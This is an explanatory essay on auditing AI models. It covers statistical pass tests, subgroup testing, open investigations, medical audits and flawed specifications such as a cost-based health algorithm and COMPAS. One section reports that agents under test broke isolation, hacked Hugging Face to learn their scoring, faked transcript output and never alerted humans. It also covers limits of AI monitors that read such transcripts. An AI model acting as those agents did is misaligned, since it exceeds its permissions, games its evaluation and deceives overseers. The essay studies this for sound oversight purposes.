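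A model that fails such a test may still be a good one. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must be more than 90% accurate. It gets 94 of 100 cases right, but a classifier with an accuracy of only 90% would do at least as well 11.7% of the time, so it does not pass at the usual 5% level. If it gets 188 of 200 right, also 94%, the figure falls to 3.2% and it passes. After the smaller test, the auditor should report that the evidence did not show that the classifier met the requirement, not that the classifier was less than 90% accurate.

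### Subgroups and multiple criteria

A model can meet its overall limit and still work badly for some of the people it affects. Suppose the hospital's model misses 2% of urgent patients under 75 and 12% of those 75 or older, who make up a fifth of urgent patients. Its overall miss rate is 4%, so it meets the criterion.

A random sample of 181 urgent patients would contain only about 36 aged 75 or over. Even if the model missed none of them, the auditor could not conclude that it met the 5% limit for this group, because a model with a 5% miss rate would also miss none about 16% of the time. The hospital would need at least 59 urgent patients in this age group, and 181 to give a good model a reasonable chance of passing. The auditor can get them by sampling older patients separately, but must then weight each age group by its actual share of urgent patients when calculating the overall miss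 rate.

Wiesbrock concludes that a tester must prove that a system meets its error limit for each group, not only on average. In his example, a driverless train is allowed to fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It fails to detect people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system fails people with dark skin 200 times as often.

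Each added test is another chance for a good model to fail. Suppose the hospital defines ten groups, tests each with 181 urgent cases, and requires a model to pass all ten tests. A model with a true miss rate of 1% in every group has a 3.6% chance of failing any one test, but about a 31% chance of failing at least one and being rejected.

Testing more groups also makes at least one false pass more likely. If the true rate were 5% in every group, the chance that at least one of the ten groups would pass is about 40%. This matters if the report presents each group's result as a separate finding, or if the supplier can choose which results to advertise. It doesn't make a bad purchase more likely if the hospital requires all ten passes, because a model that is bad for one group still has to pass that group's test.

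One remedy that Schweighofer and colleagues describe is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For ten tests and a total risk of 5%, each test may have a risk of only 0.5%, and the plan that allows no misses needs 104 cases instead of 59. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would then fail each test about 65% of the time. An auditor should therefore apply the correction only where a single false pass would do harm, and enlarge the sample to make up for it.

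### Why the plan comes first

All these calculations assume that the auditor chose the sample size, the groups and the passing rule before seeing any results. Suppose the model misses one of 59 urgent patients, and the supplier argues that this patient's record was too unusual to count. The argument may be sincere, but nobody would have examined the record so critically if the model had flagged the patient. If the auditor would always excuse a single miss, the actual passing rule is "at most one miss in 59", and a model with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%.

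The same thing happens when an auditor tries several definitions of "urgent" and reports the most favourable, or keeps adding patients until the model passes. An auditor who wants to check the results during the audit needs a sequential test, whose stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. A dated plan also protects a supplier from a client who searches the results for a group in which the model did badly by chance.

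### Specifying the conditions of use

A random sample shows how often a model fails, but a user may also need to know under which conditions it works. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes "semantic" unit tests. Each test covers one condition that a person can understand, such as the angle of a face in a photograph, and checks whether the model meets a requirement throughout a stated range. For example, a model that detects eyeglasses should not change its answer when a face looking straight ahead turns by up to 30 degrees. Formally, the requirement F(x, y) ≤ 0 must hold for every input *x* whose angle lies in the range, where *y* is the model's output.

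The method depends on a generative model, which can create images and learns a compact description of each one. One number in the description might correspond to the angle of the face. The developers build the classifier on the same description. The auditor picks a range for that number and calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest outputs the classifier could produce anywhere in the range. If even the worst of these outputs meets the requirement, the auditor has proven that the classifier meets it across the whole range. The user receives a specification sheet with the verified ranges and can check whether a new image falls inside them before relying on the model.

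Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their training method with an earlier one that guards against small changes to individual pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, both methods reached a verified accuracy of 88%, but the new one tolerated changes 25% larger. For chest X-rays, the gain was 22%.

The proof is stronger than a sample in that it covers the worst case within the range. However, it covers only the variations that the generative model has learned to represent. The developers must also design the classifier with the test in mind, which weakens the separation between developer and auditor. The proof also doesn't measure how common the conditions are. If a third of a hospital's X-rays fall outside the verified range, the proof is little help for those patients.

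In Wiesbrock's method, a modeller lists the conditions a driverless train may meet, such as kinds of weather, track curves and signals, and estimates how often each occurs and which of them go together. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, so testers can draw test cases in realistic proportions. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing the conditions into finer classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but reports experiments in which test sets based on even rough estimates worked better than those built without them. The hospital has less need of such a model because it can draw real patients from its records.

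### Testing the model or examining its development

Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025) expect certification to depend mainly on how developers work, based on two earlier studies of practitioners' views. They do not reply directly to Nessler and colleagues, and the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Certifiers may rely on development records because those are cheaper to examine than a few thousand new cases, even though the records don't contain the miss rate.

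To know whether a test is valid, an auditor has to examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Schweighofer and colleagues, who include Nessler and Hochreiter, now call it "an illusion" that performance tests alone can determine an AI system's risks and qualities. The 2023 paper already accepted that logging, human oversight and security matter, but ranked them below statistical testing. That ranking is right for a claim about the miss rate, but not for a claim about the supplier's next release.

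The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 covers statistical measures of robustness and the choice of data sets for assessing it.

### Rare harms

Random sampling becomes impractical when a failure must be very rare. To show at 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in *N*, an auditor needs about three times *N* cases with no failures. The hospital could show a miss rate below 5% with 59 urgent cases, but showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. At three minutes a record, the review would take each doctor 15,000 hours. To show that a train detects 99.9999% of people on the track, a tester would need it to detect about three million people without a miss.

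Nessler and colleagues answer that the effort is often unavoidable if the client wants high confidence. They allow some shortcuts, such as synthetic cases or extra sampling from critical situations, but only if precise mathematical arguments justify them for the specific application. Extra sampling works when the auditor knows which situations are critical. For instance, the hospital could sample more patients with chest pain and adjust the weights afterwards. Wiesbrock recommends combining his method with simulation, but the result then also depends on how realistic the simulation is.

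*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another approach, in which testers set up scenarios that target specific properties. A scenario can prove that a dangerous failure is possible, which gives the hospital a reason to reject or repair a model. It can't establish how often the failure will happen, so the hospital can't use it to estimate the miss rate.

### Changing populations

The hospital drew its sample from last winter's arrivals, so statistical theory supports conclusions only about that population. Applying them to next winter also requires assuming that patients, equipment and working practices will stay much the same. In the 2021 version of TÜV Austria's catalogue, Winter and colleagues state this assumption and warn that it may not hold in high-risk uses such as automated driving.

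If the mix of patients changes but the miss rate within each group does not, an auditor who has results for each group can reweight them to find the new overall rate without running the model again. Suppose the model misses 2% of younger urgent patients and 12% of those aged 75 and over. If the older group grows from a fifth to two-fifths of urgent patients, the overall miss rate rises from 4% to 6%, and the model no longer meets the limit. Wiesbrock uses the same kind of reweighting to relate old test results to a new domain, and notes that the auditor must also recalculate their statistical significance.

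For less familiar changes, Schweighofer and colleagues show that a model's average error can change by no more than the "total variation distance" between the old and new populations. This distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of cases. If the hospital starts to admit children and they make up 10% of arrivals, the distance is 0.1, so the average error could rise by up to ten percentage points. That is a weak guarantee for a hospital with a 5% limit. It also holds only if the correct answer for a given patient stays the same, which it would not if doctors changed their definition of "urgent".

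They therefore recommend monitoring the inputs and, when the inputs shift, checking the model on a fresh set of labelled cases to see whether the shift does any harm.

### General-purpose models

The hospital's model has one job, but a general-purpose assistant may write a poem, a contract and a computer program within an hour. An auditor has to define the assistant's field of use before drawing a random sample from it. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) requires a defined function and domain before any assessment of an application built on a foundation model, meaning a model that developers can adapt to many tasks. If the hospital used such a model to flag urgent patients, the auditor could test it on the same 2,000 records with the same limits. The result would apply only to that use and would not support a general claim by the model's developer that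 the model is safe. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of foundation models without a specific intended use to future work.

Nessler and colleagues suggest a narrower domain for assistants, the typical first prompt. An auditor could sample such prompts and measure how often the answers are factually correct or discriminatory. But a user who dislikes the first answer can search for the one they want by rephrasing the question, placing it in an imaginary setting or asking what somebody else would say. This search may produce an output that would almost never appear in a random sample. Nessler and colleagues concede that an auditor can't use randomly sampled prompts to predict how well the system will withstand such a user. To find that out, the auditor has to search in the same way.

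## Auditing as an open investigation

People who see an audit as an open investigation expect the auditor to search for serious failures that nobody listed in advance. The auditor starts from a broad concern, such as harm to patients, and chooses each new test based on earlier results.

The argument for this view is that a criterion covers only faults that somebody anticipated, and the worst faults are often unanticipated. In the hospital's audit, Version 3 missed 3 of 204 urgent adults, well within the limit. Suppose the lead auditor reads those three records instead of just counting them, and notices that all three patients needed an interpreter. Only six urgent patients in the sample needed one, so the model missed half of them. Perhaps nurses write shorter notes about patients they can't talk to, and the model has learned to associate short notes with minor complaints. Both performance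 findings would still be positive, because no criterion covers patients who need interpreters.

If the misses were random, all three would fall among those six patients in about one sample in 70,000. But the auditor could have noticed any of hundreds of other patterns, so the chance of some such coincidence is higher than that, and the auditor has to check the pattern on new patients. If the model then misses 15 of 40 further urgent patients who need an interpreter, that finding may matter more to the hospital than the overall miss rate.

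The hospital should now add a limit for these patients, as defenders of fixed criteria can point out, but it knows to do so only because someone investigated. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024), auditors currently rely heavily on specifications that the auditee itself writes. An auditor who only checks the model against those specifications will miss whatever the developers overlooked.

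### Five stages inside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for employees to audit their own company's models before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The paper argues that outside auditors usually see only a model's outputs, often after it has harmed people, whereas employees can examine the training data and question the engineers.

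The auditors compare the model with the company's own ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy. These principles serve as criteria, but they are too broad to check directly, so much of the work consists of finding out how the model could violate them. The procedure has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the model's purpose and ask whom it could harm | Product requirements and statement of principles (from the product team); ethical review; social impact assessment |
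| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; interview reports |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the model fail and rank the risks | Results of adversarial tests; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on what to do | Plan for reducing the risks; design history file; summary report |

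A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes what a data set contains and how it was collected. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, brings the records together so that a reader can reconstruct the important decisions.

The auditors begin the list of possible failures during mapping, use it to choose their tests, and update it with the results. The list takes the form of a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which people work through the ways a design could fail and what each failure would cause.

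Interviews matter because a decision that looks sensible to the team that made it can still cause problems when combined with another team's decision. Raji and colleagues want interviewers to look for what the company's metrics leave out. At the hospital, a nurse might mention that colleagues no longer double-check patients the model hasn't flagged, which the auditor wouldn't learn from the change log or the miss rate.

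During testing, the auditors design inputs to provoke the failures on their list. Like targeted scenarios for autonomous systems, these tests show only that a failure is possible, so Raji and colleagues go too far when they also use them to estimate how likely each failure is. The risk chart combines likelihood with severity, so auditors also need a random sample or records from actual use to complete it.

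### The smile detector and the child-abuse model

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two projects at an imaginary consultancy. One client makes photo booths and wants a model that triggers the camera when the customer smiles. The other wants a model that screens reports of possible child abuse.

The auditors find several problems with the seemingly harmless smile detector. People with autism may express emotion differently, and some cultures expect a serious face in a formal photograph, so the booth's design could exclude these customers. In testing, the model works less well for groups that are scarce in its training data. It also processes images of faces, which puts privacy at risk.

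The company can fix most of this. It can retrain the model on more varied photographs and treat a smile as a pose instead of evidence that the customer is happy. It can also leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on, and explain how it stores the images. Once it has made these changes, the worst outcome is an annoyed customer, so the company can go ahead.

In the child-abuse project, both kinds of error do serious harm. A false alarm adds to the load on overworked staff and may separate a family that could have recovered. A missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Adjusting the model to raise fewer false alarms would make it miss more cases. Families also can't decline to take part, unlike customers, who can leave the smile trigger off. Raji and colleagues conclude that the company may have to halt or cancel the project. It would first have to look further into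 whether the use is ethical at all and whether the team can carry out the plan for reducing the risks.

A strength of the open approach is that it lets an auditor consider whether the client should build the screening model at all, not just whether the model meets a fixed limit on the miss rate. However, invented cases can't show that the approach works in practice. The framework also doesn't specify how much inequality between groups is acceptable, so two audit teams could fill in the same documents and still disagree about whether to launch.

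The auditors also have the same employer as the people they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to stay objective, and they regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

### Compliance tests and custom tests

Benbouzid and colleagues wanted a procedure that both outside auditors and employees could use at any point in a model's life. They adapted one from ISACA, an association whose framework is widely used to audit information systems, and divided the work into planning, fieldwork and reporting.

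During planning, the auditor maps the system onto a life cycle with four steps: defining the problem, managing the data, building the model and putting it into use. Each step should have an owner, its own documents and a justified decision on whether to proceed. The auditor then assesses the risks of each step, using questions from the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. If the audit covers the user interface, for instance, the auditor would ask whether the developers regularly survey users to see if they understand the system's decisions. Organisations can reuse what they learn about the risks of a step in other projects that include it.

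Fieldwork involves two kinds of tests. In a compliance test, the auditor looks for differences between the system and its specification, such as missing documentation or an unsuitable measure of quality. If the developers' own testing was poorly thought out, the auditor can design a custom test of something the developers did not consider. The interpreter test at the hospital would be a custom test.

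The report gives the results and recommendations and states what should prompt the next audit, such as a date, a move into a new social setting or a buildup of complaints.

Benbouzid and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. The first recommends settings for a safety-relevant vehicle or machine component that engineers previously calibrated by hand. An engineer sees a ranked list of settings and picks one. The auditors found that the interface didn't make clear how uncertain the recommendations were or that the engineer should still exercise judgement. Nobody recorded which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether they were simply accepting the top one. The auditors proposed recording these choices and occasionally shuffling the list to see whether engineers would still choose the top setting when a better one was further down.

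The second pilot examined the vision system of GARMI, a robot meant to help elderly people at home. During rehabilitation exercises, the robot films the patient's face and stops if the software detects pain. The project had studied its ethical implications in depth, but it was at too early a stage to have enough records of its data and models for a full audit. The auditors listed what the team should document and asked it to show that its handling of faces, gestures and body measurements complied with European data protection law.

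The shuffled list shows what an open approach can contribute, since the developers' specification would not have led anyone to it. But the pilots provide little evidence of whether the procedure catches bad models. In the record of the calibration audit, the entries for the model's specification, training and validation are all "not known", partly because some of the data and models from development were no longer accessible. In the robot project, the data and models were not yet accessible. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early and first check whether a system can be audited.

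### Three medical models

In *ML4H Auditing*, Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) tested the models themselves, following guidelines from a group set up by the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The developers handed over the model and data and filled in a questionnaire. Test engineers studied these, ran their tests and wrote a report, discussing problems with the developers along the way.

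They audited three models: one that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina; one that detects Alzheimer's disease from the volumes of brain regions, age and gender; and one that classifies blood cells to help diagnose leukaemia. They chose these models partly based on whether the developers could share the model and test data, so models whose developers can't share them may be harder to audit.

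The auditors found a serious fault from the questionnaire alone. The retinopathy developers said they wanted to see whether AI could detect the disease early, but their model only distinguished healthy eyes from diseased ones. The auditors warned that this was a different task, because a model could score well on it by recognising advanced disease. The developers had also removed unusable photographs from the test set. For 63.4% of the patients in the set, the recorded duration of diabetes was zero years, and the developers couldn't say whether these patients had diabetes.

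The engineers then ran three kinds of tests. They compared error rates between groups of patients, used explanation methods to see which parts of the input influenced the output, and distorted the inputs to see how the model coped. For the retinopathy model the results are in the paper, and for the other two Oala and colleagues summarise them in their conference slides:

| Model | Errors by group | Influences on the output | Distorted inputs |
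|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | More missed cases among men and among patients aged 70 or over | No clear focus on relevant features such as arteries | Most errors under simulated frost and fog |
| Alzheimer's | Unequal error rates for patients aged 50 to 59 | In that group, age pushed the output towards a diagnosis | Confident wrong answers after the engineers added noise |
| Leukaemia | No test possible, because the data lacked patient details | The nucleus and body of the white blood cell, as intended | Image compression made wrong answers more confident |

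Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. The Alzheimer's data included only seven patients aged 50 to 59, so one more or one fewer error would greatly change that group's error rate. The software for comparing groups labelled a difference unfair whenever a group's error rate was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the reference group's, regardless of the group's size. It even reported bias for a group of six patients who had had diabetes for 30 years or more, although the model made no errors about them. Results from groups this small are a reason to collect more data because they can't support conclusions about the model.

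Some of the distortions were also unrealistic for medical images. Frost, for example, may obscure a street camera but is unlikely to form inside a retinal scanner. Oala and colleagues themselves call for more realistic test data for each medical field. The mismatch between the retinopathy model and its purpose is much stronger evidence than the distortion tests, and the engineers found it by asking the developers what the model was for.

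### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The broadest recent example of open investigation concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not aware of this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The test was meant to measure how many tasks the agents could solve, and a score would not have shown what else they were doing.

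OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the results. The investigators answered questions instead of judging the agents against criteria, so their work wasn't strictly an audit. But it shows what an auditor can discover without a fixed list of tests, and what can go wrong.

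Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven questions to answer, including what instructions the agents had received, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June–13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

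By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

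The investigators also found that the agents had faked output in at least 96 of the transcripts used as evidence, about 7%. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The investigators came across examples while following up that search's results, and added a search for tampering on their third visit. A team that had to keep to its original plan would have trusted these records. All the fakes they found were small and obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

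They checked how much they had not seen. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI's more thorough search found six, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

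When the investigators repeated the exercise with the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and another six to an agent in the set. METR concludes that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The sample alone supports the slightly weaker claim that, at 95% confidence, the share is above about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators needed the methods of a statistical test to learn how far they could trust their open search.

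Readers criticised the terms of the investigation in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong. Several objected to the narrow scope, and one argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the investigators back. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and states that OpenAI made no important redactions other than those the report points out. But it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

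The more serious limitation is that the August investigation covered the agents' reasoning but not their training. It therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but little evidence of whether other models will do the same. A month earlier, METR had called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produces them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

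### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages, but they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

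METR gives three reasons to doubt the AI readers' work. The readers made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may make its behaviour look better than it was. Finally, they may have lied. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators aren't confident that they would have noticed deliberate deception. At least one commenter on LessWrong asked why the investigators didn't use another company's model as a check.

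In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI readers on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When allowed to flag 5% of the innocent transcripts by mistake, the best readers caught nearly all the agents that cheated on their tasks and about 80% of those that deliberately hid their abilities.

If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain hidden abilities, an AI reader with these rates would catch 16 and miss four. It would also flag 49 of the other 980, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but unsuitable when an auditor has to catch almost every case.

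Their results don't settle METR's doubts. They did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, and these detection rates came from transcripts of agents working on benchmark tasks. The messages in METR's case were hard to understand without a lot of context. METR's totals, such as the 700 agents in the attack, are therefore more reliable than its statements that something was rare or absent. If an AI reader overlooks one transcript in five, the total will be somewhat too low, but the one agent that did something much worse could go unnoticed.

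### The cost in comparability

Benbouzid and colleagues concede that audits are hard to compare when auditors are free to invent their own tests. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two suppliers. One auditor spends three weeks on the first supplier's model and discovers the problem with interpreters, while another spends three days on the second supplier's model and finds nothing. The second model may have the same fault, even though it looks safer. Even the same auditor might examine the two models differently, because an early discovery in one would lead to different questions.

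The supplier can also reasonably complain that it built the model to meet the hospital's three criteria and may now lose the sale over a fourth that it never saw. In a standard audit, the problem with interpreters isn't a negative finding, because there was no criterion to compare the evidence with. The auditor should report it separately, and the hospital can then decide whether to add a criterion for it that applies to every supplier.

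An open search has no natural end, either. An auditor who searches for three weeks without success can say only that this search found nothing. They can't put a limit on the miss rate, as they could after testing 59 urgent patients without a miss. The auditor should therefore report who carried out the search, for how long, with what access and which tests. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest colouring in the steps of the life cycle that the auditor examined, so that readers can see what the audit left out. The colouring doesn't show how thoroughly the auditor examined each step.

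The hospital can recover much of the comparability by giving every model the same core tests and keeping part of the budget for open searching. When a search uncovers a fault, the auditor can write a test for it that others can repeat, and run that test on all the models. The health auditors moved in this direction after their first trials. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, describe standard report templates and a checklist that marks the items to check first when time is short. The ITU has also documented a second round of trial audits with a more structured process.

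The hospital still needs the open search even if it adds every discovery to the checklist, because the next version of the model may fail in a new way. It should use the core tests to choose between suppliers and the open search to decide whether the chosen model is safe to switch on. For that second decision, it matters little that nobody searched the rejected model in the same way.

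## When the specification is wrong

An auditor can draw a fair sample, count every error correctly and still mislead the hospital if the hospital asked for the wrong thing. A specification can go wrong in five ways. It can name the wrong property, metric, threshold or population, or leave out a requirement.

### Five faults

Suppose the hospital wants to spare its doctors from judging 2,000 records, so it defines an urgent patient as one "admitted within a day", which the records already show. Even if every record is accurate, this definition measures the wrong property, because admission depends on more than medical need. Doctors admit patients partly according to how many beds are free. They also admit some people who are in no immediate danger, such as a frail patient with nobody at home, and send others home the same evening after treatment that could not wait, such as an injection for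 a severe allergic reaction.

If a specification counts patients as urgent when the hospital admits them, an audit can greatly understate the model's miss rate. Suppose 200 patients in the sample are truly urgent, and the hospital admits 150 of them along with 100 others who are not. The model flags all but 10 of the 250 admitted patients, so its measured miss rate is 4% and it passes. If six of those 10 were urgent, and the model also missed 30 of the 50 urgent patients who went home, its true miss rate is 36 of 200, or 18%. An auditor can look for this fault by comparing busy days with quiet ones. If the share of patients labeled urgent falls whenever the wards fill up, the label depends on bed availability.

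The metric is the calculation that turns the results into a number. The hospital's miss rate gives every urgent patient the same weight, so a model that misses eight dislocated shoulders in a sample of 200 scores the same 4% as one that misses eight heart attacks. A separate limit for life-threatening conditions would distinguish the two models. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning model, many of which contradict each other, so a developer can often find one that makes a model look good.

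A threshold can be wrong even when the metric is right. If nurses working without the model miss only 3% of urgent patients, a 5% limit would let the hospital buy a model that misses more than they do. The limit of 250 flags could also be too high. Version 3 is well within it, flagging 21.5% of the roughly 1,000 adults who arrive each week, or about 215. But if doctors can see only 180 flagged patients promptly, about 35 will have to wait.

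The hospital may also specify the wrong population. It might test the model only on patients who saw a doctor, because their records are complete, and so leave out everyone who gave up waiting and went home. Some of those people were probably urgent cases that the staff failed to recognise, and the model may miss them too. The measured miss rate would then be correct for the tested patients but lower than the rate among all patients who arrive.

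The hospital's three criteria are carefully written, but they don't limit how long the model may take to produce an answer. They require it to work from the record as it stood 15 minutes after arrival. If it then takes 20 minutes, the flag appears 35 minutes after the patient arrived, when a doctor should already have seen any urgent patient. Version 3 could be this slow and still meet all three criteria.

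### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a wrong property comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes of extra care. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

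The researchers had unusually good access to the insurance claims the algorithm used, the scores it produced, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the health and costs of Black and White patients with the same score.

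The developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor checking whether the score predicted costs equally well for both groups would probably have passed it.

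At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so testing it against a ban on the use of race would not have revealed the problem.

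To find out how much this affected who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the target. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile:

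| Target | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, while that group's share of total costs fell by about four percentage points. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

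The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the disparity was peculiar to one hospital. However, the number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because a condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. The programme exists to help the patients who would benefit most. Illness is a better target than cost, but it is still a proxy for benefit, because health systems only assume that the sickest patients would benefit most.

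Doctors made the final decision on enrolment but corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. An auditor therefore can't assume that the people who use a model's scores will make up for a bad target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, which would have exposed the fault early.

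### COMPAS and two criteria for fairness

The best-known dispute about a metric concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe developed it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the news organisation published in 2016, compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. Scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and it counted a new arrest as reoffending. These are the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants:

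| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| People with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

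Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge sees the score without knowing who will reoffend, so in the company's view a fair score must mean about the same thing for everyone. By this standard COMPAS did fairly well, since 63% and 59% are close.

The two criteria conflict because the groups have different base rates, or shares of people who reoffend. For example, in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those a score rates high risk could reoffend, and the score could identify 60% of all those who reoffend.

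| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| High risk, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| High-risk ratings that are correct | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

People in Group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk as their counterparts in Group B. Raising Group B's rate to 40% to match Group A's would mean giving high-risk ratings to another 24 people who would not reoffend. Only 12 of Group B's 44 high-risk ratings, or 27%, would then be correct, so a high-risk rating would no longer indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

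The general relation is

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

where *f* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates high risk, *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If *v* and *m* are the same in two groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the score never raises a false alarm. With the base rates in Broward County, a score with equal *v* and equal *m* would still have given Black non-reoffenders a medium or high score about 1.6 times as often as White ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the conflict between the criteria accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

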